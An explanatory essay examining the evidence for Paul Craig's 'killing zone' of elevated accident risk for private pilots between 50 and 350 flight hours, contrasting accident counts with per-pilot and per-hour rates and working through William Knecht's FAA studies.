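# Do private pilots become more dangerous after a few hundred flight hours? The evidence, the rival explanations and what they imply for AI agents

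## The claim that pilots are most at risk between 50 and 350 hours

In his 2001 book *The Killing Zone*, the American flight instructor Paul Craig claims that private pilots are most at risk of an accident between about 50 and 350 total flight hours, and that the risk is lower later. He calls this range the "killing zone". Total flight hours are the usual measure of experience and count all the time a pilot has logged in any aircraft, including lessons. If Craig is right, pilots with moderate experience are in more danger than those with very little, even though one would expect practice to make them safer. A similar pattern might hold for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with tools. Whether it does depends first on whether pilots really show the pattern, and then on what causes it.

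The book's current publisher, Aviation Supplies & Academics (ASA), makes the stronger version of the claim. According to ASA's *The Killing Zone*, pilots are "at the greatest risk of being involved in an airplane accident" between 50 and 350 hours. According to the notes to Sporty's' *Pilot's Discretion Podcast, episode 123*, on which Craig was the guest, pilots in this range are involved in more fatal accidents than anyone else. That claim is weaker because it compares totals, which depend on the number of pilots in the range as well as the risk to each one. Craig gives the limits as "about" 50 and "about" 350 hours, while the first edition's blurb on Goodreads' *The Killing Zone* gives 40 to 250.

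### From student to instrument rating

General aviation is civil flying other than scheduled airlines and charter, much of it private flying in small aircraft. Americans flew 28.4 million hours of it in 2023, according to AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*. Craig's data are American, so the relevant rules are those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

A beginner applies to the FAA for a student certificate and starts flying with an instructor. To fly alone, the student needs an endorsement from the instructor, who may give it only after teaching the required skills and judging the student proficient. Solo trips to distant airports also need approval. A student may never carry passengers and may not fly for a business. In *The Killing Zone*, Craig (2026) writes that a good instructor lets the student decide whether the day is fit for flying but holds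 a legal veto over that decision.

The veto ends with the private pilot certificate, which lets a pilot carry passengers and decide alone whether to fly. To earn it, a student must pass a practical test with an examiner, called the checkride. The law requires at least 40 hours of flight time, or 35 at schools that train under a stricter set of FAA rules, but Craig puts the average at the checkride closer to 65. Craig's own examiner called the certificate a licence to learn, which made no sense to Craig at the time. *Flying Near Mount Stupid* (2019), an article in Vector, the magazine of New Zealand's aviation regulator, quotes Craig's later description of new pilots as "caught between two worlds", fully legal but without having had the chance to learn from experience.

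A new private pilot may not fly in cloud. Under visual flight rules, the pilot has to navigate and keep the aircraft level by looking outside. With further training the pilot can earn an instrument rating, which permits flight in cloud or poor visibility by instruments alone. Before 1986 a candidate needed 200 total hours to take the instrument test. The FAA cut this to 125 and later abolished the minimum, though it still requires 50 hours in command on cross-country flights, which are trips to another airport. According to *Risk Management For New Pilots*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA judged that instrument training would be safer than leaving new pilots to build up hours unsupervised. The regulations now also let students take the private certificate and the instrument rating in a single checkride. Craig contributed to this change, and Craig's university tested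 the combined checkride in a trial course funded by NASA.

By these figures, the average checkride comes slightly after 50 hours. A pilot who goes straight on to the instrument rating has usually flown more than 100 hours by the time of the instrument test. At 250 hours, a pilot can qualify for a commercial certificate, which allows paid flying. Most of a pilot's formal progress after the first solo can therefore fall within Craig's range of 50 to 350 hours.

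Someone who flies only for pleasure takes years to get from 50 hours to 350. The FAA researcher William Knecht assembled records of about 39,000 pilots who had no instrument rating. The totals in his paper, *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015), work out to an average of about 67 hours a year for each pilot. At that pace, the 300 hours take about four and a half years.

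### Three editions and what Craig counted

Craig's method has stayed much the same for 25 years. He goes through official accident reports, sorts the accidents by the pilot's total flight hours, and looks for the range of hours where they are concentrated.

The first edition (2001) counts fatal accidents from 1983 to 1999. The starting year had personal significance for Craig, who became an instructor in 1983 and, in AviatorCast's *Hangar Talk w/ Dr. Paul Craig* (2014), described the deaths since then as failings of instructors, Craig included. Craig had wanted to call the book *The Danger Zone* and thought the publisher had probably pushed for a more sensational title.

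*Fly Like A Pro* (2002) gives detailed numbers for nearly the same period. It is an unsigned article on the website StudentPilot.com, though Vector attributes passages from it to Craig. Its chart covers 2,501 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 among student and private pilots of single-engine aeroplanes with up to 1,000 hours. In 1,874 of them, or three quarters, the pilot had 500 hours or less. The range from 50 to 350 hours contains 57% of all the accidents but takes up only 30% of the chart's width. Above 350 hours the number of accidents drops and then declines slowly.

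The 57% figure may be the basis for the most lurid version of the claim, which appears in the first edition's blurb. As reproduced in Awesome Books' *The Killing Zone*, the blurb says the zone kills "more pilots than all other periods put together". That is true of the accidents on the chart, but the chart leaves out commercial and airline-qualified pilots, and everyone with more than 1,000 hours.

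Among pilots with an instrument rating, fatal accidents cluster later. AOPA reports that half of them happened between 250 and 550 hours.

The second edition (2013) covers 2000 to 2011. By then, many small aircraft had autopilots, satellite navigation with moving maps, and screens instead of dials, and Craig wanted to know whether these changes had helped. There were fewer accidents in total, but the hump was in the same place. According to AOPA's *Train your brain*, pilots with 51 to 350 hours had the most fatal accidents. In the AviatorCast interview, Craig called these raw numbers and warned that such numbers can mislead when the amount of flying changes.

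*The Killing Zone Updated* (General Aviation News, 2026) announced the third edition, which came out around the turn of 2026. The new edition adds the years 2012 to 2023, but the larger change is that it counts general aviation accidents of every kind, while the earlier editions centred on fatal ones. Craig told Sporty's that there were 12,406 accidents and that the pilot was unhurt in 72% of them. For private pilots with up to 1,000 hours, Craig separately counts 3,588 accidents from 2012 to 2021, 514 of them fatal. A chart in the same chapter groups these accidents by the pilot's flight hours, in blocks of 50.

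Craig points out that those blocks do not line up neatly with the certificates. Few people become private pilots in under 50 hours, and many pilots with 50 to 100 hours are still students. Craig concludes that much, but not all, of the rise after 50 hours comes from new pilots flying without an instructor's supervision for the first time.

Craig's main explanation for the zone is that the instructor's oversight keeps students safe but ends at the checkride. According to Knecht's summary, the 2001 book added that pilots in the zone are overconfident because they have mastered the aircraft, yet they lack experience with rare and difficult events.

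### An older saying

Pilots seem to have said something like this well before Craig's research, but the saying is hard to date. In the thread *Total flight hours and accident rates* on a biplane owners' forum, a contributor recalls reaching 500 hours as a pilot in the Vietnam War and getting a letter from home in which their father called a 500-hour pilot the most dangerous thing on earth. That would put the idea in the 1960s or early 1970s, but the date rests on one person's memory decades later. Code7700's *1981 Stupid Pilot Tricks*, a former Air Force pilot's memoir, gives an undated "old saying" that complacency is worst at 100 hours, at every further hundred up to 500, and again at 1,000. Instructors still cite such numbers. Flying's *When Are Pilots the Most Dangerous?* mentions the period around 50 hours after the private certificate, and milestones such as 500 or 1,000 hours.

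The oldest related claim that can be roughly dated appears in Time's *Transport Airsumptions*, from about 1938. It reported that a new magazine, *Air Facts*, blamed 90% of crashes outside scheduled flying on faulty piloting, and most of that on limited experience or incomplete instruction. This is the ordinary view that beginners crash because they lack experience or training, and it doesn't include a dangerous period after the beginner stage. The folklore that does include one disagrees about when it occurs, and several of the figures fall outside Craig's range of 50 to 350 hours. Craig replaced the anecdotes with a tabulation of accidents.

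### How dangerous general aviation is now

AOPA's safety institute publishes a yearly analysis of US general aviation accidents, and the latest, from November 2026, covers 2024. According to Aviation International News' *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026), there were 1,064 accidents that year, 164 of them fatal, down from 1,097 and 186 in 2023. The accident rate fell from 3.86 to 3.69 per 100,000 flight hours, and the fatal accident rate fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

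Noncommercial aeroplanes, the group closest to Craig's private pilots, had a slightly higher rate of 0.64 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, or about one every 156,000 hours. A pilot who flew from 50 to 350 hours at this average risk would have about a 1 in 520 chance of a fatal accident. The average includes pilots of every level of experience, so it doesn't show whether the actual risk over those 300 hours is higher or lower.

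The same report gives some idea of what changed when Craig began to count accidents of all kinds in the third edition. Landings accounted for 332 of the 902 noncommercial aeroplane accidents in 2024, but only five of those landing accidents were fatal. Weather accounted for 23 accidents, of which 14 were fatal. A count of all accidents therefore consists largely of bad landings, while a count of fatal ones gives much more weight to flights into cloud and other rare disasters, so the hump in the third edition is made up of rather different events from the hump in the first two.

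The FAA's own figures are higher. Its *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 195 fatal accidents in fiscal year 2024, or 0.68 per 100,000 hours, the lowest rate since the agency began tracking it in 2009. Both sets of figures imply slightly under 29 million hours of flying, so the gap must come from which accidents each body includes and the different twelve-month periods they cover.

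### Who keeps the records

All of these numbers, including Craig's, are based on the files of two federal bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes a report on each one, with the circumstances, details of the pilot and a finding of probable cause. This takes about two years, according to the AOPA Air Safety Institute's *Overall Accident Data*. The reports can be very detailed. In one case that Craig retells, an aircraft stalled and crashed just after take-off at Midland, Texas, in 2018. Investigators established that the pilot had 192 flight hours and an expired medical certificate, was not allowed to carry the passenger on board, and had not flown with their former instructor for several years.

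The FAA, which certifies pilots, has records on those who have never had an accident as well as those who have. Knecht describes two relevant databases. The office that oversees flying standards keeps a list of pilots, and the medical certification division keeps their total flight hours and the hours they report for the previous six months. A private pilot under 40 can go five years between FAA medicals, and an older one two years, so the hours on file for any particular pilot may be well out of date.

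Investigators record how much experience a pilot had at the time of a crash, but for pilots who don't crash there is at best a figure from their last medical. Craig's charts of accidents by flight hours need only the NTSB's files. Estimating how likely a pilot in each band is to have an accident also requires the FAA's files.

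## Why a peak in accidents need not be a peak in risk

A band of flight hours might contain many accidents because flying is more dangerous for pilots at that stage, or because pilots at that stage do more of the flying. Craig's charts show only accident counts, so they would look the same in either case.

### Four measures of danger

The accident count is the number of accidents among pilots in an experience band. It is the right figure for deciding where to spend money on training, because a band with many accidents has many to prevent, whatever the reason for the high count.

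The per-pilot rate divides a year's accidents by the number of pilots in the band. It gives the chance that a typical pilot in the band will have an accident within the year, given how much such pilots usually fly. An insurer who sells yearly policies would want to know this.

The per-hour rate divides the accidents in the band by the hours that pilots in the band flew. It measures how dangerous each hour of flying is, so pilots don't look more dangerous just because they fly more.

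The hazard is the chance that a pilot who has reached a certain number of flight hours will have an accident in the next hour. It comes closest to telling readers of Craig's book whether they are in more danger at 150 hours than they were at 60. The per-hour rate for a band is only the average hazard across it. Suppose the hazard is five times its usual level for the first ten hours after the checkride and then drops back. If pilots fly equal amounts at every point in a 100-hour band, the rate for the whole band will be only 1.4 times the usual level, and a reader couldn't tell from it how high the hazard was in those ten hours.

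A simple product connects the count with the rates:

accidents in a year = pilots in the band × hours each pilot flies that year × accidents per hour

Accident counts can peak at a certain level of experience because more pilots are at that level, because those pilots fly more hours, or because they have more accidents per hour. Dividing the count by the number of pilots removes the first factor, but calculating accidents per hour also requires the hours flown.

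For 2004, the NTSB's *Annual Review of Aircraft Accident Data* gives 1.17 accidents per 1,000 active student pilots, 3.04 per 1,000 private pilots and 4.49 per 1,000 commercial pilots, who are qualified to fly for pay. The NTSB suggested that the commercial rate may be higher simply because those pilots fly more hours in a year, but it couldn't compare the groups' accidents per flight hour because nobody compiled flight hours by certificate.

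Where estimates of hours flown exist, dividing accidents by them can greatly change how dangerous a type of flying appears. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that experimental amateur-built aeroplanes had 21% of the fatal accidents among the types it reviewed but flew 4% of the hours. Corporate flying had about 1% of the fatal accidents and 14% of the hours.

### An invented example with constant risk

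In this made-up example, certified pilots have exactly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, whatever their experience. Together they fly only 200,000 hours a year in the band from 0 to 100 total hours, because most of a pilot's first 100 hours are training and students don't count as certified pilots. They fly 800,000 hours a year in the next band, then 500,000 and 350,000 in the two after that, because some people give up flying and others cut back.

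| Total flight hours | Hours flown in a year | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 200,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 100–200 | 800,000 | 8 | 1 |
| 200–300 | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 300–400 | 350,000 | 3.5 | 1 |

(The 3.5 is an average over many years.) The accident count quadruples after the first band and then declines, much as it does in Craig's charts. The example is constructed with no such rise and fall in risk, but someone who saw only the accidents might conclude that pilots become four times as dangerous soon after the checkride and then slowly become safer.

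Dividing accidents by the number of pilots would not necessarily remove the peak. Suppose that pilots with between 100 and 200 hours fly 80 hours a year, while those in each of the other bands fly 50. The four bands then contain 4,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 7,000 pilots, and the per-pilot rates are 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 fatal accidents per 1,000 pilots. The peak is smaller, but it remains because pilots in that band fly more. The accident rate per hour is the same in all four bands.

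The per-hour rate is also the hardest to get, because private pilots don't have to report how much they fly. As NTSB's *Current Procedures for Collecting and Reporting U.S. General Aviation Accident and Activity* (2005) explains, the FAA instead surveys a sample of registered aircraft owners each year, and the usual accident rates for general aviation depend on their answers. *Risk by experience*, a page on a website that analyses NTSB accident records, points out that because the survey samples aircraft, it can be used to estimate the hours flown in a particular model of Cessna, but not to separate the hours flown by pilots with 100 hours from those flown by pilots with 5,000. According to the same page, no public dataset separates hours flown by pilot experience.

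### Knecht's study of accident counts

Knecht (2012), in *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours*, asked whether a smooth curve could describe counts like Craig's. Knecht split accidents from the NTSB's database into eight samples by period (1983 to 2000, or 2001 to May 2011), severity (fatal or serious) and whether the pilot had an instrument rating. The samples ranged from 164 to 1,823 pilots. Knecht sorted each sample into bands of 100 flight hours and fitted several standard types of curve.

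Three distributions (gamma, log-normal and Weibull) fit about equally well, accounting for between 86% and 99% of the variation from band to band, but only after Knecht replaced flight hours with their logarithm. The raw data have a very long tail, with a few pilots beyond 20,000 hours, and the logarithm compresses it.

The accident counts certainly have a hump. The largest sample covers fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 among pilots without an instrument rating. With Knecht's parameters, the gamma curve for this sample peaks at about 117 hours, with roughly 410 accidents per 100-hour band, and falls to 193 by 340 hours.

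But 340 hours is also the median, so half of the accidents in this sample happened to pilots with more experience. In the later sample, the median for fatal accidents without an instrument rating was 421 hours, beyond the end of Craig's zone. For pilots with the rating, the medians were 1,135 and 1,241 hours. Knecht concluded that the killing zone might be wider than Craig had thought.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what can be inferred from accident counts. The median flight hours of pilots in accidents depend on how experienced the pilots flying are, as well as on which of them are most at risk. The rise from 340 to 421 would be expected if pilots in the 2000s had more hours on average. Knecht was cautious about causes. Three different curves fitted the data, and each could arise from a different underlying process, so the good fit didn't favour any particular theory.

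Knecht also listed reasons why the number of accidents would fall at higher hours even if nobody flew any better:

- Flying costs a lot of time and money, so fewer pilots reach each successive level of experience, and others stop because of age.
- Pilots who earn an instrument rating drop out of the sample without one, though they may go on flying as much as before.
- Professional pilots count their commercial hours towards the total. Commercial flying has far fewer accidents, so these pilots move up through the bands without running the usual risk of private flying.

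Even hours flown are an imperfect measure of exposure. Knecht notes that a pilot who makes short trips has more take-offs and landings per hour than one who flies long distances. Two such pilots could handle each landing equally well and still have different accident rates per hour.

### How much of the hump follows the number of pilots

In the 2015 paper, Knecht compared two charts of instrument-rated pilots, both sorted into 100-hour bands of flight time. One covered 832 pilots who had serious or fatal accidents between 2003 and 2007, and the other covered 27,528 pilots who had no accident. The charts looked "suspiciously similar". The correlation between them was .845, where 1 would mean that accidents rose and fell in exact step with the number of pilots. Squaring the correlation gives about .71, so about 71% of the variation in accident counts between bands follows the number of pilots.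 In Knecht's view, most of the killing zone seen in counts could reflect the falling number of pilots at higher hours.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a large difference in risk. Suppose that, in the invented example, the risk in the band from 100 to 200 hours were twice the risk in the others. The accidents would then be 2, 16, 5 and 3.5, and their correlation with hours flown would still be about .95, which is higher than Knecht's figure. The 71% also isn't the share of accidents that the number of pilots explains, and the remaining 29% doesn't have to be risk, since chance alone will scatter the counts in bands that contain only a few accidents.

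Knecht's check is a strong reason to distrust the counts, but risk itself may still peak. The check also covers only pilots with an instrument rating, so it largely leaves out the new private pilots whom Craig worries about most. Fatal accidents among instrument-rated pilots peak later, at about 500 hours on the curves in the 2012 study. When Knecht then divided the number of accidents by the number of pilots, the rate still rose and fell for both groups.

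A rougher comparison is possible for pilots of all kinds. AOPA's *2007 Nall Report* (2007) calls the first 500 hours "the most critical" and says that pilots with 500 hours or less had 33.5% of the accidents in 2006 and 25.5% of the fatal ones. But it also says that 34% of AOPA's own pilot members had 500 hours or less. If the members are typical of pilots in general, the less experienced pilots had about as many accidents as their numbers would predict, and fewer fatal ones. The members may not be typical, and averaging over 500 hours could easily hide a peak, but the figures don't support the word "critical". The accompanying chart is titled "Accident Rates by Hours of Experience", although it plots shares of accidents.

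### How the width of the bands changes the picture

Besides the number of pilots, the width of the flight-hour bands can produce a peak in accidents, because a wide band includes more accidents than a narrow one even when the risk is the same.

*Risk by experience* sorts 3,001 fatal accidents since 2008 into bands by the pilot's total flight hours. It covers aeroplanes flying under the FAA's general operating rules, which apply to most private flying, and omits accidents for which the pilot's hours are missing. The last column of the table below adjusts the page's counts for the width of each band.

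| Total flight hours | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per 50 hours of band width |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 77 | 77 |
| 50–100 | 77 | 77 |
| 100–150 | 102 | 102 |
| 150–250 | 195 | 98 |
| 250–350 | 193 | 97 |
| 350–500 | 204 | 68 |
| 500–1,000 | 509 | 51 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 554 | 28 |
| 2,000–5,000 | 538 | 9 |
| Over 5,000 | 552 | no upper limit |

Much of the apparent rise in danger with experience in the unadjusted counts comes from the wider bands used at higher flight hours. There are 509 fatal accidents between 500 and 1,000 hours and only 102 between 100 and 150, but the first band is ten times as wide. Per 50 hours, the figures are about 51 and 102. Experienced pilots also fly more, which is the reason *Risk by experience* gives for warning that its chart misleads.

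With the adjustment, Craig's hump reappears. It is fairly flat from 100 to 350 hours, then declines. But these are still accident counts, and adjusting for width doesn't account for the number of pilots or the hours they fly.

Only 567 of the same 3,001 accidents, or 19%, involved pilots in the killing zone of 50 to 350 hours, while 55% involved pilots with more than 1,000 hours. The first edition's blurb had claimed that the zone accounted for a majority. Among pilots with up to 1,000 hours, the zone's share rises to 42%. It was 57% on StudentPilot.com's older chart, which also left out commercial and airline-qualified pilots, who have more hours on average.

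The website's counts are unofficial, but they agree reasonably well with older published figures. Pilots with up to 1,000 hours had 45% of the fatal accidents on the website, compared with 47% of all accidents in the NTSB's review of 2004. Pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours had 17% of the website's fatal accidents, compared with 16.3% in AOPA's report on 2006. Missing data are a bigger worry. According to Flying, investigators often lack full information on a pilot's experience, especially after fatal accidents. If these gaps are more common at some levels of experience than at others, they will distort the chart.

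The NTSB used bands of 200 hours for pilots with up to 1,000 hours. Its counts for 2004, which include accidents of every severity, are 259, 186, 119, 97 and 83. They fall steadily, with no hump. This doesn't contradict Craig, because the band from 0 to 200 hours combines the first 50 hours, which have few accidents, with the part of the hump that has the most. The band from 1,001 to 2,000 hours has 260 accidents, about as many as the first band, but it is five times as wide, so it averages only about 52 per 200 hours. The same kind of data can therefore show a rise with experience, a fall, or a hump in between, depending on where the bands begin and end.

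### Craig's reply, and the denominators in the later editions

In December 2014 a Goodreads reviewer who worked with accident data for an aviation agency wrote that Craig's book repeatedly confused accident frequencies with accident rates, and that about 70% of the zone might be an artefact. Craig replied on the same page in February 2017, thanking those who had pointed out that "frequency of accidents and the rate of accidents are not interchangeable". Craig believed the second edition had explained this better, and hoped the book would save lives "no matter what statistical calculations are applied".

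The reply accepts the distinction but doesn't give a rate. The second edition's best-known result is a count of fatal accidents. In May 2017, another Goodreads reviewer mentioned a chapter near the end of the book in which Craig tries to calculate the risk for pilots with different numbers of flight hours. The reviewer didn't name the edition or give the result, and thought the attempt came too late to change the book's premise.

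The third edition partly concedes the point. Its chart of private pilots' accidents from 2012 to 2021 plots the number of accidents. Craig writes that one would logically expect fewer accidents in the higher blocks of flight hours because fewer private pilots are in them, and mentions that private pilots can go on to earn a commercial certificate. Craig also points out that few people become private pilots in under 50 hours, so the number of accidents could rise and then fall without any change in risk. Yet the same chapter describes the jump after 50 hours as an increase in accident "rates", and Craig told Sporty's that the zone had "the higher accident rates".

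Craig does use a denominator in one place, to compare students with private pilots. From 2012 to 2021, students flying solo had 661 accidents, and there were on average 160,797 active student pilots, or one accident for every 243 students. Private pilots with up to 1,000 hours had 3,588 accidents, and there were on average 166,001 private pilots, or one accident for every 46. Craig calls this a comparison of raw numbers and believes that the instructor's oversight explains the difference.

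These figures divide ten years of accidents by the number of pilots in an average year, so the chance of an accident in any one year is a tenth of the figure given. The accident count for private pilots excludes those with more than 1,000 hours, but the total of 166,001 private pilots includes them, so the true gap between students and less experienced private pilots may be wider than it looks. However, student certificates issued since a rule change in 2016 never expire, so the student total may include people who have given up, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

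The larger problem is that the comparison doesn't account for hours flown. It counts only students' solo accidents, and students spend much of their training with an instructor on board. On Craig's figures, private pilots had about 5.3 times as many accidents per head. If they flew 67 hours a year, the average in Knecht's records of pilots without an instrument rating, their accident rate per hour would match that of students who averaged about 13 solo hours a year. That is quite plausible for a course that takes about 65 hours in total. Students might therefore have fewer accidents per head than private pilots but be no safer per solo hour.

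## The FAA study that divided accidents by pilots

Knecht divided accidents by the number of pilots in each band of flight hours, from 45 hours upwards. Craig had done this only once, to compare students with private pilots as a whole. *The “killing zone” revisited* (Knecht, 2013) appeared in the journal Accident Analysis & Prevention, and the 2015 FAA report describes the data, method and results in detail. The accident rate per pilot rises and then falls, but it peaks well beyond Craig's 350 hours. Much of the rise may come from differences in how much pilots fly at each stage.

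### Where the data came from

The data came from an earlier FAA project, *Effects of Training School Type and Examiner Type on General Aviation* (Knecht and Smith, 2013), which investigated whether the type of school a private pilot had attended, or the type of examiner who had tested them, made a difference to later accidents. School type made no difference, and the apparent effect of examiner type rested on 22 accidents. To allow for experience, Knecht and Smith added total flight hours to their statistical model and found no significant effect of hours. A plot of the data showed that the accident rate was highest at intermediate hours, a pattern the model missed because it could only fit a rate that rose steadily or fell steadily.

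The study drew its accident pilots from a list of 7,342 people involved in general aviation accidents between January 2003 and late August 2007. The FAA has recorded schools and examiners only since 1995, so the researchers could use only pilots who had earned a private certificate since then. They also excluded anyone who wasn't the pilot in command and anyone whose accident record they couldn't match to an FAA file. That left 1,868 pilots, or 25% of the list. For comparison, they started with 302,685 pilots in the FAA's files and kept 65,819, or 22%.

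Knecht adds the two groups together to get 67,687 pilots. Knecht and Smith had assumed that the 65,819 already included the accident pilots. If so, the total counts 1,868 people twice, but this would change the rates by only about 3%. The difference in the share of pilots kept from each list matters more. If the two original lists were otherwise comparable, keeping 25% of one and 22% of the other makes every rate about a sixth too high. The shape of the curve would be distorted only if the share of pilots lost varied with experience.

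Knecht describes all the accidents as serious or fatal, but the numbers make this doubtful. The original list averages about 1,580 people a year, close to the total for accidents of every severity implied by the NTSB's 2004 figures. Knecht's count study included only 1,528 pilots in serious or fatal accidents in the later of its two periods, from 2001 to May 2011. The rate study covers less than half as many years and lost three quarters of its list, yet it still includes more pilots than that. If the list included minor accidents, the rates largely describe damaged aircraft rather than deaths.

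Flight hours were also recorded at different times for the two groups. For pilots who had accidents, they are the hours at the time of the accident, and for everyone else, they are the hours reported at the last FAA medical, which might have been years earlier. A pilot who reported 90 hours and has since reached 150 still counts as having 90, which makes the lowest band look fuller and its accident rate look lower. Knecht and Smith also removed everyone with fewer than 45 hours on file, assuming they were students. Some had probably qualified since their last medical, so leaving them out makes the rate in the lowest band look higher, and nobody knows which error is larger.

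### From noisy bands to a smooth curve

Knecht separated pilots with an instrument rating from those without one and sorted each group by flight hours into bands 100 hours wide, up to 32,500 hours, except that the first band runs from 45 to 100. Knecht calculated the annual rate for each band by dividing the number of accident pilots by the total number of pilots in the band, then dividing by 4.65. A band with 10 accident pilots out of 1,000 would have a rate of about 2.2 per 1,000 pilots a year.

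These rates vary widely at high hours, where a band may contain only one or two pilots. A single accident then gives a very high rate, and the next band may have no accidents. Knecht first tried wider bands, which hardly helped because the accidents tended to cluster in neighbouring ones. Discarding extreme values removed very few of the erratic bands, and averaging each band with its neighbours badly distorted the hump.

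The eventual solution was to let reliable bands count for more. If a band contains n pilots and has a rate of r, its weight is

weight = (n − 1) ÷ (r × (1 − r))

This is a standard formula that gives less weight to rates that chance could easily have changed. A band with 1,001 pilots gets 100 times the weight of a band with 11 pilots and the same rate. Knecht added a small constant because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when the rate is exactly 0 or 1. Bands with no pilots get no weight.

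As a side effect, the weights give a band with no accidents more influence on the curve than a band with the same number of pilots and a few accidents. Many high-hour bands have no accidents because they have so few pilots, so the weighting may pull the curve too low at high hours.

Knecht then fitted this curve to the rates:

rate at x hours = b + A × g(ln x − δ)

g(y) = y^(α−1) × e^(−y/β) ÷ (β^α × Γ(α))

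Here g is the gamma distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the area under it equal to 1. The parameters α and β determine the shape and width of the hump, δ moves it sideways, and A stretches it vertically. Knecht included the constant b as a base rate because every flight carries some risk, however experienced the pilot is. As in the count study, the curve uses the logarithm of flight hours.

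| | A | α | β | δ | b | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instrument rating | .0130 | 64.38 | .0924 | .3648 | .0025 | .654 |
| Instrument rating | .0174 | 51.35 | .0890 | 2.243 | .0011 | .775 |

The last column is the squared correlation between the curve and the actual rates, after weighting, so 1 would be a perfect fit. Knecht calls these fits moderate, but surprisingly good for such noisy data. They are this good because the weights are concentrated at low hours, where most of the pilots are. A curve could therefore score well on this measure and still be badly wrong about experienced pilots.

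### Where the curves peak

The report doesn't state where the curves peak, but the parameters determine it. The base rate b raises the whole curve and A stretches it, so neither moves the peak. That leaves g, which is highest where its slope is zero, at y = β(α − 1). Since y is ln x − δ, the peak is at

x = exp(δ + β(α − 1))

For pilots without an instrument rating, this is exp(.3648 + .0924 × 63.38), or about 500 hours. For those with the rating, it is exp(2.243 + .0890 × 50.35), or about 830 hours. Both are above 350 hours, where Craig's zone ends.

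The curve for pilots without the rating gives these values:

| Total flight hours | Accidents per 1,000 pilots a year | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 77.5 | 2.6 | 1 in 380 |
| 250 | 6.8 | 1 in 150 |
| 500 | 9.5 | 1 in 105 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 1 in 250 |

The rate therefore climbs throughout Craig's zone. At 350 hours, where Craig says the danger eases, the rate is 8.7 and still rising. At 1,000 hours it is 7.2, slightly higher than at 250. Knecht's earlier counts of fatal accidents among pilots without the rating peaked at about 117 hours in the largest sample. The samples differ, but dividing by the number of pilots should move the peak to higher hours, because fewer pilots have that much flight time.

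The position of each peak is uncertain, though. Knecht considers the predictions fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without the rating and 500 for those with it, and both peaks lie beyond those limits. Knecht and Smith had earlier fitted a similar curve to the same data, but with no base rate and with each band weighted by its number of pilots. Their parameters put the peaks at about 870 hours without the rating and 1,040 with it. The heights of the peaks hardly differ between the two fits, but their positions differ by hundreds of hours. The rise over the first 250 hours is much better supported than any particular peak.

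### Risk beyond 2,000 hours

Knecht concludes that a killing zone exists but may be far broader than Craig thought, with relatively high risk lasting "well beyond the 2,000-hour mark" before it levels off. In the curves, the accident rate at 2,000 hours for pilots without an instrument rating is still 1.6 times the base rate. For pilots with the rating, it is about 5.8 per 1,000 pilots a year, more than five times their base rate of 1.1.

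Knecht calls the conclusion tentative, mainly because the study has few pilots with high flight hours. The margins of error around both curves widen greatly in that range.

One is the base rate, b. The formula makes the curve approach b at both ends, so it assumes that the newest and the most experienced pilots have almost the same underlying risk. For pilots without the rating, the curve is at 2.6 in the first band and the base rate is 2.5. The first band contains many pilots and carries a lot of weight, so it probably strongly influences the level to which the curve falls thousands of hours later. If the most experienced pilots were in fact much safer than beginners, that would be hard to show with this formula.

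The other is the restriction to pilots certificated since 1995, which meant that nobody in the study had held a private certificate for more than about 12.7 years. A pilot who passed the checkride at 65 hours, Craig's average, must have averaged at least 150 hours a year to reach 2,000. Someone who reached 2,000 hours by flying 60 hours a year for over thirty years would have qualified too early to be included. The upper part of the curve therefore describes people who built up hours unusually fast, many of them perhaps as professionals, and may not apply to private pilots with long experience.

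### Whether equal bands allow for hours flown

Knecht argues that dividing accidents by pilots accounts for the number of pilots, and that flight-hour bands of equal width "will control for risk exposure". The second claim would be right if the study had followed each pilot from, say, 200 hours to 300 and recorded whether they had an accident, because every pilot who completed the band would have flown the same 100 hours.

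But the study divides a year's accidents in each band by the number of pilots in that band at one time. This per-pilot rate goes up when the pilots in a band fly more, even if the bands are all the same width.

Knecht's own data show how much difference this can make. Knecht estimated the hours each group flew in a year by doubling the six-month figures from pilots' medicals.

| | No instrument rating | Instrument rating |
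|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 39,327 | 28,360 |
| Accident pilots in 4.65 years | 1,036 | 832 |
| Estimated hours flown in a year | 2,630,452 | 7,805,950 |
| Hours per pilot a year | 67 | 275 |
| Accidents per 1,000 pilots a year | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 8.5 | 2.3 |

The two groups have almost the same accident rate per pilot, with the instrument-rated pilots slightly worse, but the pilots without the rating have 3.7 times as many accidents per hour. Knecht and Smith had found in their final model that instrument-rated pilots had more accidents, and weren't sure whether to believe it. Instrument-rated pilots fly about four times as much, so one would expect them to have more accidents per pilot unless each hour were about four times safer.

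The true difference in risk between the groups is probably smaller than 3.7. The study leaves out accidents on airline and charter flights, but the hours that pilots report at medicals include any such flying they do. For this reason, *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) excluded pilots whose last medical was of the kind required for commercial flying. Such pilots have most of their accidents in personal flying but don't report those hours separately. Knecht and Smith may have widened the gap further by counting accident pilots as instrument-rated only if the rating applied to the type of aircraft in the accident, while accepting any instrument rating for the other pilots.

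Mills and Greenhaw object to rates per pilot per year because such rates rely on the "unwarranted assumption" that all pilots fly the same amount. They compared pilots who held ordinary FAA medical certificates with pilots using BasicMed, a simpler alternative introduced in 2017. Among pilots in their seventies, those with ordinary certificates had 5.9 accidents per 1,000 pilots a year and those using BasicMed had 3.8, a statistically significant difference. Per 100,000 flight hours, the rates were 9.9 and 7.3, and the difference was no longer significant.

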